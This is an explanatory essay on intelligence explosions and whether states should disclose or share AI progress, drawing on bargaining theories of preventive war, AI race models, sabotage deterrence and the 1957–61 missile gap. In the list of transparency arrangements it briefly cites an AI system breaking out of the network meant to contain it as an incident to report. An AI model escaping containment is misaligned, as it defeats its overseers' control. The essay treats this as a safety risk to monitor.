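# Transparency and Knowledge Sharing Between Nations During an Intelligence Explosion, and Why States Resist Them

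## What an intelligence explosion is, and what nations could show each other about it

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems speed up AI research so much that capabilities rise far faster than before. As of December 2026 none has happened, though AI companies already have their own systems do a growing share of their research. If one began inside a single country, that country might make years of progress in months, and its rivals might not find out in time to respond. Some researchers therefore want states to tell each other how far their AI has advanced, or even to share what they have learned. Governments received similar proposals about atomic energy as early as 1946 and have often rejected them.

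### From Good's machine to automated research

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician Good (1965) imagined a machine that could far outdo any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one such activity, this machine could design a better one, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. The paper's abstract begins with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

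Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that the argument only works if the step repeats, with each system building a better one. Good's original version required a machine that surpasses people at everything, but the current version only requires AI systems to be good at AI research, which mostly means writing code, running experiments on computers and deciding what to try next.

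Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, define the explosion as an acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. They focus on software, meaning better training methods, data and code for existing chips. New chip factories take years to build, whereas a company can use an improved model for research almost at once.

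In an intelligence explosion, a company trains a model that can do some of the company's research, and runs many copies of it. The copies find better ways to train and run models. The next model can then do more of the research, and the same chips can run more copies of it, so the next round goes faster.

Estimates by Chan and colleagues imply that OpenAI's chips could run enough copies of an expert-level model to do the work of 20 million human researchers. They estimate that the chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day, and that a model uses roughly 500,000 tokens to do what a researcher does in a day. Allowing for a tenfold error either way, the range is 2 million to 200 million, while the leading companies employ thousands. The estimate assumes that an expert-level model would need no more computing power to run than today's models.

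More researchers do not guarantee faster progress, because good ideas also get harder to find. Chan and colleagues put the two forces into one equation for the growth of software quality, A:

$dA/dt = A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$

Here E is the amount of research labour, λ measures how much extra labour adds to progress, and β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find as software improves. Once AI does all the research, better software means more (or better) researchers, so E rises in proportion to A. Whether progress then speeds up or slows down depends on the ratio r = λ/β. Each doubling of software quality takes less time than the one before if r is above 1, and more time if r is below 1.

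Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r, based on past progress in three areas of AI research, are between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan and colleagues average these estimates and start from today's pace, at which software improvements double training efficiency about every 4.5 months. In their calculation, each doubling takes about 76 per cent as long as the last. About 17 months after AI begins doing all the research, which it does not yet do, progress would be ten times as fast as today, and what now takes a year would take about five weeks.

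### Why the loop might stall

The main reason for doubt is that research may get harder, or run short of computers, faster than AI can add researchers. The estimates of r are consistent with this, since in two of the three research areas the 90 per cent range extends below 1, to 0.73 in one and 0.38 in the other. The data also come from years in which companies were buying far more chips, so some of the progress attributed to better ideas may have come from more computing power. On the other hand, most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, and including them would raise r.

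Compute, the computing capacity that companies use to train, run and study AI models, could also limit an intelligence explosion, because researchers need chips to test ideas. If useful tests have to grow in proportion to the largest models, the limited data available suggest that software improvements alone could not produce an explosion. Chan and colleagues concede this and say that nobody has the data to settle whether tests must grow that way.

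Work that AI cannot yet do can also slow an intelligence explosion. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes getting more research out of each chip on tasks AI already handles from widening the range of tasks it can handle. Gains of the first kind are eventually limited by the work people still have to do. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes a small case of this inside the company, where AI now writes code so quickly that human review has become the bottleneck. Training also takes time. A large run can last three months or more, and Ord shows that the most extreme growth curves, which head for infinity by a fixed date, are impossible unless the time for each cycle of improvement shrinks towards zero.

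Growth could still be very fast for a while. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, puts the chance that the software loop would speed itself up at about 50%, which is high for a government deciding whether to worry about a rival.

### How a lead of months could become a lead in power

Suppose two countries follow the 17-month curve above, one of them 4.5 months behind the other, and neither copies anything. At the start, the follower's software is half as good as the leader's. At the end, the follower is still 4.5 months behind, but the leader's software is about thirty times better than the follower's. This widening gap is why Ord expects self-improving AI to make a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

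Better AI becomes military power when the same systems are applied to other work. Chan and colleagues think a state could then turn a modest lead in military research or operations into a decisive one, for example in cyberspace. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), considers a slower example, in which AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times faster by 2030. By 2040 the field would have made a century's worth of progress. Submarines that carry nuclear missiles deter an attack because enemies cannot find them. In 2040 the last of the twelve Columbia-class submarines that the United States plans for this role would not yet have made its first deployment, but the science of finding submarines would already be fifty years beyond what planners expected at the end of that submarine's service life.

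The submarine case is an illustration, not a forecast, and it is still disputed how much AI will speed up science. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that fields that advance through reasoning and simulation would speed up most, while slow or costly experiments would hold others back. If so, a lead would probably show up in hacking well before it did at sea, because even a very good sensor design needs materials, factories and testing.

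The economic route to power is less certain, because rivals can copy the leader's technology. Two economies that grow at the same steady rate keep the same relative size. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers what happens if advanced AI makes growth speed up as an economy gets larger. The larger economy then pulls away, and a country or trading bloc with more than half of world output could eventually produce far more than the rest of the world. But the essay concludes that this would take a large, well-coordinated effort to stop other countries from copying the leader's technology, against the wishes of companies that want to sell it abroad.

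In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) simulated two competing economies under thousands of different assumptions. In some runs, copying and slow investment eroded the lead. In others, even a modest lead compounded into extreme dominance, sometimes without any intelligence explosion, because the leader learned from using AI more widely or reinvested the profits. The model assumes that AI can fully replace human labour and works reliably, so its exact outcomes deserve little weight. The more relevant result here is that the follower gains much more by acting while the gap is small, and that most interventions do little once an intelligence explosion is driving the gap. News of a rival's progress therefore loses value quickly. The timing of such news also matters for peace, partly because a state that expects to fall behind permanently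 may consider striking first.

### What outsiders can see, and what they can copy

What could a state learn about a rival's progress without the rival's help? That depends on which ingredient of AI it looks for.

Compute, which consists of specialised chips, is the easiest ingredient to see. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) notes that most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres, and that a handful of factories make nearly all the advanced chips. Satellite pictures, power supplies and purchase records help to find these sites. Smuggled chips and chips at military sites are harder to trace. Compute is also the hardest ingredient to copy, since a rival has to buy or make the chips.

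However, seeing a data centre does not reveal whether it is being used to answer customers' questions or to train a successor model. Pruet and colleagues warn that a discovery AI makes in a small data centre might be essentially impossible for an adversary to see from outside. Anthropic says that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos.

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run it. Other states cannot see them from outside, and they are very easy to copy. The weights of the largest openly released models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but Barnett points out that a cluster of only a few chips can then run it. A state also could not easily prove that it had deleted a model, because ordinary training leaves copies of the weights on many machines.

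Algorithmic insights are methods that get more capability from the same compute. Some are short enough for a researcher to remember and explain in conversation, so they can reach another country without any transfer of files or hardware. Barnett cites estimates that better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the low end, a state that obtained a year's worth of a rival's methods would gain as much as it would from tripling its chips. The same trend weakens any arrangement that relies on counting chips, because smaller and smaller clusters become worth hiding.

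### Showing and sharing

Transparency means that a state lets others learn what it is doing and how far it has got. Knowledge sharing means that it gives them technical knowledge they can use themselves. Suppose one country tells another that its newest model can do a month of research in a day, and lets the other's officials test this. This is transparency, because the officials learn how far behind they are but not how to build such a model. If the first country also explains how it trained the model, it is sharing knowledge, and the other country can start catching up.

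Transparency and knowledge sharing can happen separately. A country might share its training methods without disclosing how many chips it has. But showing a result can also teach others something. When OpenAI announced o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering, it published a graph in which performance rose with the amount of computing spent on each answer. Forethought judges that the announcement alone made similar systems much easier to build. Rivals now knew that the approach worked and roughly where to look.

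The possible arrangements run, roughly, from the least to the most revealing:

1. With incident alerts, a government warns others when an AI system has done something dangerous, such as breaking out of the network meant to contain it.
2. In declarations, it reports facts about its own programme, for example where its large data centres are and what its best models can do.
3. Monitoring of computing adds measurements to its word, with devices or records that show how many chips it is running and for what kind of work.
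4. Inspectors on site come from other countries to examine the chips and records and to question the staff.
5. In an exchange of selected technology, states give each other particular models or methods, perhaps in return for limits on what each will build.
6. Under publication of nearly all research, they make their advances public as a rule and hold back only a few exceptions, such as results that would help someone build a weapon.

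The first four steps are forms of transparency and the last two are knowledge sharing. The order is not strict, because a device that logs every job on a chip could reveal more than an inspector who only counts chips. Several current proposals begin near the top of the list. Chan and colleagues recommend that countries share incidents and agree on which early-warning signs to report, and Barnett suggests that governments exchange the locations of major data centres and updates on their AI's abilities. Barnett's plan for halting development goes further. It would place all large chip clusters under international monitoring and, if the monitoring fails, have foreign inspectors confirm that the machines are off.

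Every step raises the questions of whether it could keep pace with events and whether states would accept it. If progress ran at ten times today's speed, a yearly declaration could be out of date by as much as a decade of present-day progress before the next one arrived. States might refuse a step because the leading country could lose its lead, and the country behind may not want anyone to know how weak it is.

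## How sudden or hidden power gains can lead to war

A country that expects a rival's AI to leave it permanently behind might attack while it still can. Political scientists call this preventive war, which means fighting now to avoid facing a stronger rival later. Research on its causes helps show which dangers of an intelligence explosion better information could reduce, and which would remain even if every government knew exactly how advanced the others' AI was.

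### Why states fight when a deal would cost less

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist Fearon (1995) asks why rational leaders ever go to war. Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 1, one of them has a 70 per cent chance of winning a war over it, and each would lose 0.1 by fighting, whoever wins. The stronger state can expect 0.6 from war (0.7 minus the 0.1 lost by fighting) and the weaker state 0.2. Any split that gives the stronger state between 0.6 and 0.8 is better for both than fighting. Because war always involves some loss, such a split nearly always exists, so an explanation of war has to show why the states fail to agree on one.

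One of the two reasons Fearon finds convincing is private information. Leaders know more about their own forces and resolve than their rivals do, and they have a motive to mislead, since a state that seems stronger gets better terms. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russia refused to make concessions because it thought itself much the stronger. Japanese leaders knew their chances were better than Russia believed, because they had good intelligence about Russian forces in the region and had watched their own army improve for a decade. But they could not use this knowledge to get a better deal. Russia had no reason to believe a boast, and a convincing account of how Japan planned to win could have helped Russia counter the plan.

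The other reason is a commitment problem, in which a deal fails because one side will later be strong enough to break it and no higher authority can enforce it. In 1914 German leaders feared that Russia's growing army would let it push harder in the Balkans against Germany's ally Austria-Hungary. Russia could have promised to hold back, but nobody would have believed it, because a stronger Russia would have been tempted to push anyway. Fearon doubts that this fear alone caused the First World War, but he thinks it made Germany much more willing to risk war.

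### When one side is about to become much stronger

A small example shows how a commitment problem can start a war. Two states divide a prize worth 1 in each of two periods. Each side loses 0.1 by fighting a war, and the winner of a first-period war keeps the prize in both periods. One state is declining, and its chance of winning a war falls from 0.7 in the first period to 0.2 in the second. As in Fearon's model, the rising state sets the terms, and the declining state either accepts them or fights.

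If the declining state fights now, it can expect 0.7 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.3. If it waits, it can get at most the whole prize, worth 1, in the first period. In the second period, a war would be worth only 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 to it, so the rising state will offer no more than that. Waiting therefore yields at most 1.1, so the declining state does better to fight.

| Chance of winning now | Chance next period | Expected gain from fighting now | Most it can get from peace |
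|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.4 |

A state whose chance falls from 0.5 to 0.2 ends up just as weak but stays at peace, because it has less to gain by fighting now.

The war in the 0.7-to-0.2 case is wasteful because a peaceful split could leave both states better off. If the declining state took the whole first prize and 0.4 of the second, it would get 1.4, and the rising state would get 0.6 instead of the 0.5 it expects from war. The rising state would gladly promise this split today, but in the second period it could keep 0.9 of the prize instead of 0.6, and its rival knows that. Neither state has misjudged anything. Fearon also stresses that the declining state may fight even if it expects no attack, because it fears the peace terms it would later have to accept.

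Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that the same mechanism lies behind several kinds of war. When both states know everything relevant, the declining state (state 2) still prefers to fight if

$M_2(t) > 1 + \delta\,[B - M_1(t+1)]$

The left side is what state 2 can secure by fighting now. On the right, 1 is the whole of this period's prize, B is the value of all the later prizes, and $M_1(t+1)$ is the part of B that the rising state (state 1) could secure by force once it is stronger. The bracket is therefore the most that state 1 can credibly leave to its rival. The factor δ reduces the value of what comes later. In other words, war follows when power shifts by more in one period than the two states would save by not fighting. In Powell's model, the declining state makes the offers, which turns the 0.7-to-0.2 case into a tie at 1.3, but any larger fall leads to war.

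The size of a shift in power matters only relative to how much a war would destroy. In a version of the model where the prize recurs forever and both states are patient, Powell's condition implies that a war that destroys a tenth of the prize is worth fighting to prevent a fall of more than about 11 percentage points in the chance of winning. If war destroyed half the prize, no fall would be large enough to justify fighting. The speed of the shift also matters. Powell describes a model of Fearon's in which states bargain over territory that itself adds to military strength. As long as each small concession changes the balance only slightly, the states never fight, because one more small concession is always at least as good as a war. War in this model requires a sudden jump in power, which an intelligence explosion could cause.

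Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) object in *The Armed Peace* that this theory does not explain how fighting solves the commitment problem. The two-period example solves it only by assuming that the winner keeps the prize for good. After a real war, the loser might recover, and the old fear would return. The objection is especially strong for AI, because destroying a data centre does not destroy what the researchers know.

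### Build-ups that a rival can see, and build-ups it cannot

In Powell's model of preventive war, the balance of power shifts without either state choosing it, as it might when one economy outgrows another. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, point out that most large, fast power shifts come from military investment, which a government chooses. A rival that sees the investment can threaten to attack before it adds to the government's power. If the threat is believable, the government gains nothing by investing, and peace holds however large the shift would have been. War can therefore occur in Powell's model even with full information, but not in Debs and Monteiro's, where the rising state can choose not to invest.

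Suppose the weaker state in the example has to build a new weapon to become stronger, and that until it does, the two states split each prize by strength, 0.7 to 0.3. If it does not build, the weaker state gets 0.6 over the two periods. If it builds openly, its rival attacks, and it can expect only 0.5. If it builds secretly and succeeds, it gets 0.3 now and 0.9 later, for a total of 1.2 minus the cost of the weapon. The weaker state would gain so much from building secretly that the stronger state has reason to suspect a hidden programme even where none exists, and it may attack on weak evidence.

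Debs and Monteiro think this happened in Iraq. In a blog post written before their article appeared in print, they argue that the United States invaded in March 2003 mainly to stop Iraq from acquiring nuclear weapons, which would have protected Saddam Hussein's government from American attack for good. The war of 1991 had suggested that the United States could easily beat a non-nuclear Iraq. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American leaders no longer trusted their intelligence agencies to spot a threat in time, and they worried that Iraq might give a bomb to terrorists. After years of disputes with inspectors, Iraq let them return in 2002, but their findings were ambiguous and the United States wanted certainty. It became clear only after the invasion that Iraq had no nuclear weapons and no consistent programme to make them.

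North Korea did have a nuclear programme, but the United States did not invade. Debs and Monteiro attribute the difference to the damage North Korea could do to American allies with conventional weapons alone, which would have made a preventive war far more destructive. They also argue that a North Korean bomb would have changed less, because the United States already had few options there.

The political scientist David Lake blames the Iraq war on bias and self-delusion in both capitals. Debs and Monteiro reply in the post that leaders could reasonably act on the poor information they had. But they concede that their account relies heavily on fear, and that their theory cannot explain why the Bush administration saw an Iraqi bomb as so grave a danger. Their account also assumes that American leaders sincerely believed in the threat, which critics of the war dispute. Despite these doubts,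 the case still supports the narrower point that inspectors inside the country could not settle the matter, because Iraq had to prove that something did not exist.

### Promises about power a state does not yet have

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, apply the theory to a future in which the United States gains powerful AI well before anyone else. Rivals might fear that it would acquire a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lasting ability to get its way by every means of power, and use it to end their existence as independent states. Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince these rivals that it would hold back.

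Two problems could make American promises hard to trust during an intelligence explosion. The power shift problem is that penalties which would restrain the United States today might not restrain a far stronger United States later. Sums of money that look huge now could be trivial after an AI-driven boom, and other countries might no longer be able to punish a broken promise. The type shift problem is that a country's aims can change, either because a new government takes office or because the same leaders become more aggressive once dominance is within reach. A rival that knew exactly what today's American leaders want still would not know what their successors will want.

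These obstacles weaken most of the usual ways to make a promise believable. A president could publicly pledge to respect other countries' sovereignty, but American voters might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the United States gained by it. Sacrifices meant to show good intentions work no better, because an aggressive government would make them too, just to avoid an attack until it was strong enough. Patell and Guest are more hopeful about a deposit that the United States would lose if it broke its word. The deposit would have to be worth more than world dominance, though, and nobody has tried anything like it.

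The strongest assurance a state could give its rivals would be to build only AI systems that cannot, or will not, help destroy another state. Developers do not yet know how to make models refuse such requests reliably. Rivals would also have to confirm that the systems they know about have these limits and that no secret systems exist. The absence of secret systems would be hard to prove, as it was hard to prove before the 2003 invasion that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction.

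Patell and Guest are more hopeful about the situation rivals will probably face, in which nobody is sure that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that it would use one to destroy them. Modest reassurance might then be enough to keep a worried government from attacking. The advantage might also be temporary, in which case the reassurance only has to hold until others catch up. But this hope depends partly on rivals' uncertainty, which a very open AI programme could remove by showing them that the advantage is real and close.

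### Would a rival really attack?

There are good reasons to think governments would not fight a preventive war over AI, although they have fought preventive wars before. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that policymakers have no experience of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. An attack might also fail to stop the rival's programme. The two leading AI powers, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons, so either would risk nuclear war by attacking the other to stop work that looks harmless from outside.

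Rendall and colleagues recall that the United States accepted some risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. They think a government might do so again if a rival's AI were visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion. They also point to Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. An AI race would make a crisis there more dangerous, and a war could begin over the island even if neither side had planned to attack the other's AI projects.

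Fearon himself is sceptical that AI would overturn nuclear deterrence. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, he argues that a defender could use decoys, disconnect its control systems from outside networks and find other ways to deliver its weapons, and that no attacker could test a disarming strike realistically beforehand. If he is right, even a country with a vast lead in AI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival, so there would be less to gain from a lead, and less reason to fear one, than many writers on AI assume. However, Karl Mueller points out in another chapter that leaders act on what they believe. A government that wrongly thinks its nuclear forces are about to become useless has the same motive to strike as one that is right.

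All of this makes an open war between nuclear powers over AI progress unlikely, and a more limited attack less unlikely. Powell's condition also supports this, because a smaller power shift justifies an attack when the attacker expects to lose less from it. A state would lose far less by hacking a data centre than by invading, at least if the victim does not retaliate.

### Threatening to disable AI projects

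In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that states could use the threat of sabotage to keep the peace, and that they are already close to doing so. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang was then running the data company Scale AI. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, in which neither of two nuclear powers attacks because both would be destroyed. Under MAIM, a state that tries to dominate the others through AI must expect them to disable its project before it succeeds.

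The response would escalate in steps:

1. Spies get into a developer's messages, devices and buildings.
2. Saboteurs secretly spoil training runs or make chips fail more often.
3. Hackers openly attack data centres or the power plants that supply them.
4. Armed forces strike the same targets physically.
5. Governments attack many data centres at once, or threaten things that have nothing to do with AI.

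Hendrycks and colleagues expect cyberattacks to be enough to stop a rival's AI project in most cases. They want governments to tell each other in advance what steps they would take, build data centres far from cities, and agree not to fortify them. The model for this agreement is the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences so that both would remain vulnerable.

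MAIM relies on the same logic as the visible build-up that Debs and Monteiro describe, and it has the same weakness, since it works only if states can see the project. A state has to know which data centres are training a dangerous new model and which are only answering customers' questions. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise this and argue that the threat of sabotage would give states leverage to demand inspections. But inspectors at the large sites would miss a breakthrough at a small one, which Pruet and colleagues think an adversary might be unable to see at all. A state that cannot tell what is happening may attack a harmless project, as the United States did in Iraq, or notice a dangerous one too late to respond.

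Sabotage may not achieve much either. Rendall and colleagues say it is unclear whether cyberattacks would work. Even after a successful attack on a data centre, copies of the model weights might survive elsewhere, and the researchers would still know their methods. The attack would only delay the rival, so the attacker would probably have to strike again, each time against a better-prepared target. If only bombing would work, the attacker would have to bomb a nuclear power, and that rival might reasonably doubt the attacker would do it.

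Secrecy also makes sabotage a weaker deterrent. A threat deters only if the other side knows that it will suffer for crossing a line, and a company that blames its own software for a failed training run will start another. Hendrycks and colleagues see an advantage in sabotage that can pass for bad luck, since training runs often fail on their own. But a government on the lookout for sabotage may also mistake an ordinary fault for an attack and retaliate.

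A state would also have to give up a great deal to avoid the threatened sabotage. A government that gives up a secret weapon loses little else, but one that stops its companies from improving their AI also loses medicines, economic growth and commercial products, so it may prefer to risk sabotage. AI progress is therefore partly like the arms programmes that Debs and Monteiro study and partly like the economic growth in Powell's model, which no threat can stop.

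### What better information would change

Transparency can prevent wars that start from a misjudgement. A state might believe its chance of winning will fall from 0.7 to 0.2, when its rival's research will really lower it only to 0.5. It would then choose a war worth 1.3 to it over a peace that could be worth 1.4. If the rival can show how modest its progress has been, the reason for war disappears. Such mistakes seem likely with AI, so two governments could each enter a crisis expecting to win. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, that tests of its abilities are imprecise, and that secret cyberattacks could leave a state weaker than its leaders realise.

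It is less certain how often this kind of mistake causes wars. Fearon looked for crises in which leaders inferred from a rival's refusal to back down that it was militarily stronger than they had thought, and he knew of no clear case. Leaders revise their views of a rival's determination much more often. A transparency arrangement that covers only chips and test results would therefore leave out determination, which matters a great deal in a crisis.

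Accurate information can also make war more likely. Britain made concessions to Hitler while it was unsure of his aims, and became more willing to fight as it grew confident that nothing it was willing to give would satisfy him. Powell therefore observes that uncertainty about Hitler's aims was not the reason Britain went to war in 1939. Similarly, a state that expects its chance of winning to fall from 0.7 to 0.5 will keep the peace, but it may attack if an honest report from its rival shows that its chance will fall to 0.2.

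Transparency also doesn't remove the leader's later temptation to use its advantage. In the 0.7-to-0.2 case, both states already know everything, and the declining one still fights. Fearon mentions a different solution, in which the rising state hands over some of the sources of its new strength. European powers sometimes did this by letting their rivals gain territory to match their own conquests. If the rising state gave away enough to leave its rival with a 0.5 chance in the second period, peace would again be worth up to 1.4 to the rival. With AI, this would mean sharing knowledge, because a follower doesn't gain power just by learning how far behind it is.

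## Whether knowing a rival's progress makes a race safer

Rival states can cause a disaster without fighting if each neglects safety in order to build a dangerous technology first. Two mathematical models of such races give different answers on whether the rivals would take more care if they knew how far the other had got. The "missile gap" of 1957 to 1961, when many Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was pulling ahead in long-range missiles, is a partial test.

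### A race in which carelessness buys speed

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) imagine several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, which measures how good it is at building AI, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. A winner with a safety level of 0.4 therefore has a 60 per cent chance of causing a disaster, however careful the losers were.

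A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 minus its enmity, which measures how much it minds losing. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, while for a team with an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that two teams know each other's capability and the leader is ahead by Δ. The leader wants to be as careful as it can without losing. If it chooses safety level s, the follower can only overtake by cutting its own safety below s − Δ, so winning that way is worth at most s − Δ to the follower. If the follower lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s, where e is its enmity. It therefore stays behind as long as

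$(1-e)s \ge s-\Delta$, which simplifies to $s \le \Delta/e$.

The leader picks the highest safety level that meets this condition:

$s = \min(1,\ \Delta/e)$

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5 instead, the follower could win with a level just under 0.3. Winning would be worth almost 0.3 to the follower, compared with 0.25 for letting the leader win. When the leader's level is 0.4, both options are worth 0.2 to the follower, so it has no reason to overtake.

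With a lead of 0.6, Δ/e is 1.2, so the leader can take every precaution and there is no disaster. The follower could win only by cutting its safety below 0.4, which would be worth less to it than the 0.5 it gets from losing to a completely safe leader. If the teams are exactly tied, disaster is certain, because each keeps undercutting the other's safety until neither takes any precautions.

### Why more information can raise the danger

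Armstrong and colleagues compare this race with two others, one in which each team knows only its own capability and one in which no team knows even that. They assume that capabilities are random numbers between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. A larger μ makes ability matter more, because carelessness can never add more than 1 to a team's score. With two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

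| μ | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

A team that knows nothing has an even chance of winning, and cutting safety improves that chance only slightly, so it takes few risks. Once teams know their own capability, the weak ones realise they can win only by being careless. Once they also know each other's capability, two strong teams that would otherwise have been careful may find they are nearly level, and both cut safety. When capabilities vary widely, pairs of similar teams are more common than pairs of weak ones, so disclosure raises the danger in the rows where μ is 2.

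The paper's abstract concludes that danger increases the more teams know, but the third row is an exception. When ability matters little and enmity is low, full disclosure is safer than private knowledge, as Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge in the body of the paper. The large increases in the table come mostly from teams learning their own capability, which no transparency agreement would cause. In 2013 it was reasonable to argue that AI researchers did not know how close they were to success. A company that tests its models every few weeks knows much more about its own position, so the step from the fourth column to the fifth is the relevant one for transparency between states. That step raises the danger in two rows, lowers it in one and makes no difference in another.

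### What luck changes

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep most of this model but reject the assumption that the higher score always wins. Research involves luck, and a weaker team sometimes makes the discovery first. In their model, state 1 wins with probability

$P = \dfrac{1}{1+\exp[-m(k_1-k_2)]}$

where k₁ and k₂ are the two states' scores and m is the decisiveness of the race. If m is 0, the race is a coin toss. A state whose score is 0.1 higher than its rival's wins 60 per cent of the time if m is 4, and 73 per cent of the time if m is 10. As m grows without limit, luck disappears and the results match those of Armstrong and colleagues.

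The effect of luck is easiest to see with two equally capable states that know they are equal. If one state cuts its safety slightly, its chance of winning rises by m/4 times the cut. Winning rather than losing is worth es to it, where e is the enmity between the states and s is the safety level both have chosen. But the cut also adds to the risk of disaster if that state wins, which it does half the time. The gain and the added risk balance at s = 2/(me), so each state chooses that level, or 1 if that is lower. At an enmity of 0.5, the race is completely safe if m is 4, but the chance of disaster is 60 per cent if m is 10 and 90 per cent if m is 40. Without luck, disaster would be certain between these two states.

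Emery-Xu and colleagues use the same three information settings and find that disclosure has two opposing effects. States compete less if they learn that they are far apart, but cut safety to get ahead if they learn that they are close. In the main simulation, with a μ of 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, disclosure makes the race safer when m is below about 6 and more dangerous when it is higher. The harm from disclosure comes from close races, where the incentive to cut safety falls quickly as luck becomes more important. When capabilities stay private, a weak state still has reason to take risks because it expects its rival to be stronger.

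Decisiveness probably rises as a technology matures. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on nuclear fission. By 1942 the American and British governments were much more confident that a bomb would work, and the United States then spent heavily to build one first. It later tested the bomb even though the physicist Edward Teller had feared that a nuclear reaction might ignite the atmosphere. Calculations had shown this was improbable, but Teller and his colleagues worried until after the test.

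The outlook in the model is also worse if the loser's work can cause a disaster too. Each state then gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions, so both take fewer. In a plain-language summary of the paper, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager warn readers not to rely too heavily on any one model, including theirs.

### The missile gap

The fear of a missile gap began in August 1957, when the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental missile. Within weeks it also launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. In *Remarks of Senator John F. Kennedy, in the Senate, August 14, 1958*, Kennedy warned that the most dangerous years would be 1960 to 1964. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged such fears, and in February 1959 he announced that his country was mass-producing the missiles. The CIA's analysts accepted this as fact, according to *Closing the Missile Gap*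 (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), a history written for the agency.

In February 1960 the American intelligence agencies agreed on an estimate that projected far more Soviet launchers than the Soviet Union went on to build:

| Middle of | Joint projection | Air Force projection | Actual launchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 140–200 | 185 | 4 |
| 1962 | 250–350 | 385 | 38 |
| 1963 | 350–450 | 640 | 91 |

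The analysts had little evidence. By April 1960 they had confirmed only one launch site, the Soviet test range. They calculated that a large programme would need as many as 500,000 construction workers, but they could find no sign of them. The Air Force replied that the agencies were missing the evidence. In May 1960 Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane on its way to photograph suspected missile sites, and the flights over the Soviet Union ended.

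The first usable satellite pictures arrived in August 1960, and by the following summer better ones had revealed two Soviet missile complexes. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet military intelligence officer who was passing secrets to the CIA and Britain, reported in the spring of 1961 that the Soviet missile programme hardly existed. A *National Intelligence Estimate* (1961) of 21 September, which the State Department has since published, cut the estimated number of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25, although the Air Force still believed there were about 50. The Soviet Union had apparently chosen to build only a few of its cumbersome first missiles while it developed a better one.

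On 21 October the deputy secretary of defense, Roswell Gilpatric, made the American advantage public. He told business leaders in Hot Springs, Virginia, that even after a surprise attack the United States could hit back at least as hard as the Soviet Union could by striking first. President Kennedy and the State Department had approved the speech, according to Time's *Our Real Strength*. In a later interview for the broadcaster WGBH, Gilpatric said that the government wanted to reassure its allies and show Khrushchev that it did not feel weak. He also recalled that officials knew by February or March 1961 that the missile gap favoured the United States. If so, they knew before their own intelligence agencies, whose joint estimate in June still gave the Soviet Union 50 to 100 launchers.

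Kahan and Long (1972), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis*, explain that after the exposure, Soviet leaders knew the United States could both count and locate their few, poorly protected missiles. They began to fear an American first strike, and the defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, accused the United States of preparing one. Catching up in intercontinental missiles would have been slow and very expensive, so in 1962 Khrushchev instead sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba, which suddenly doubled the number of nuclear warheads Soviet missiles could deliver to the United States.

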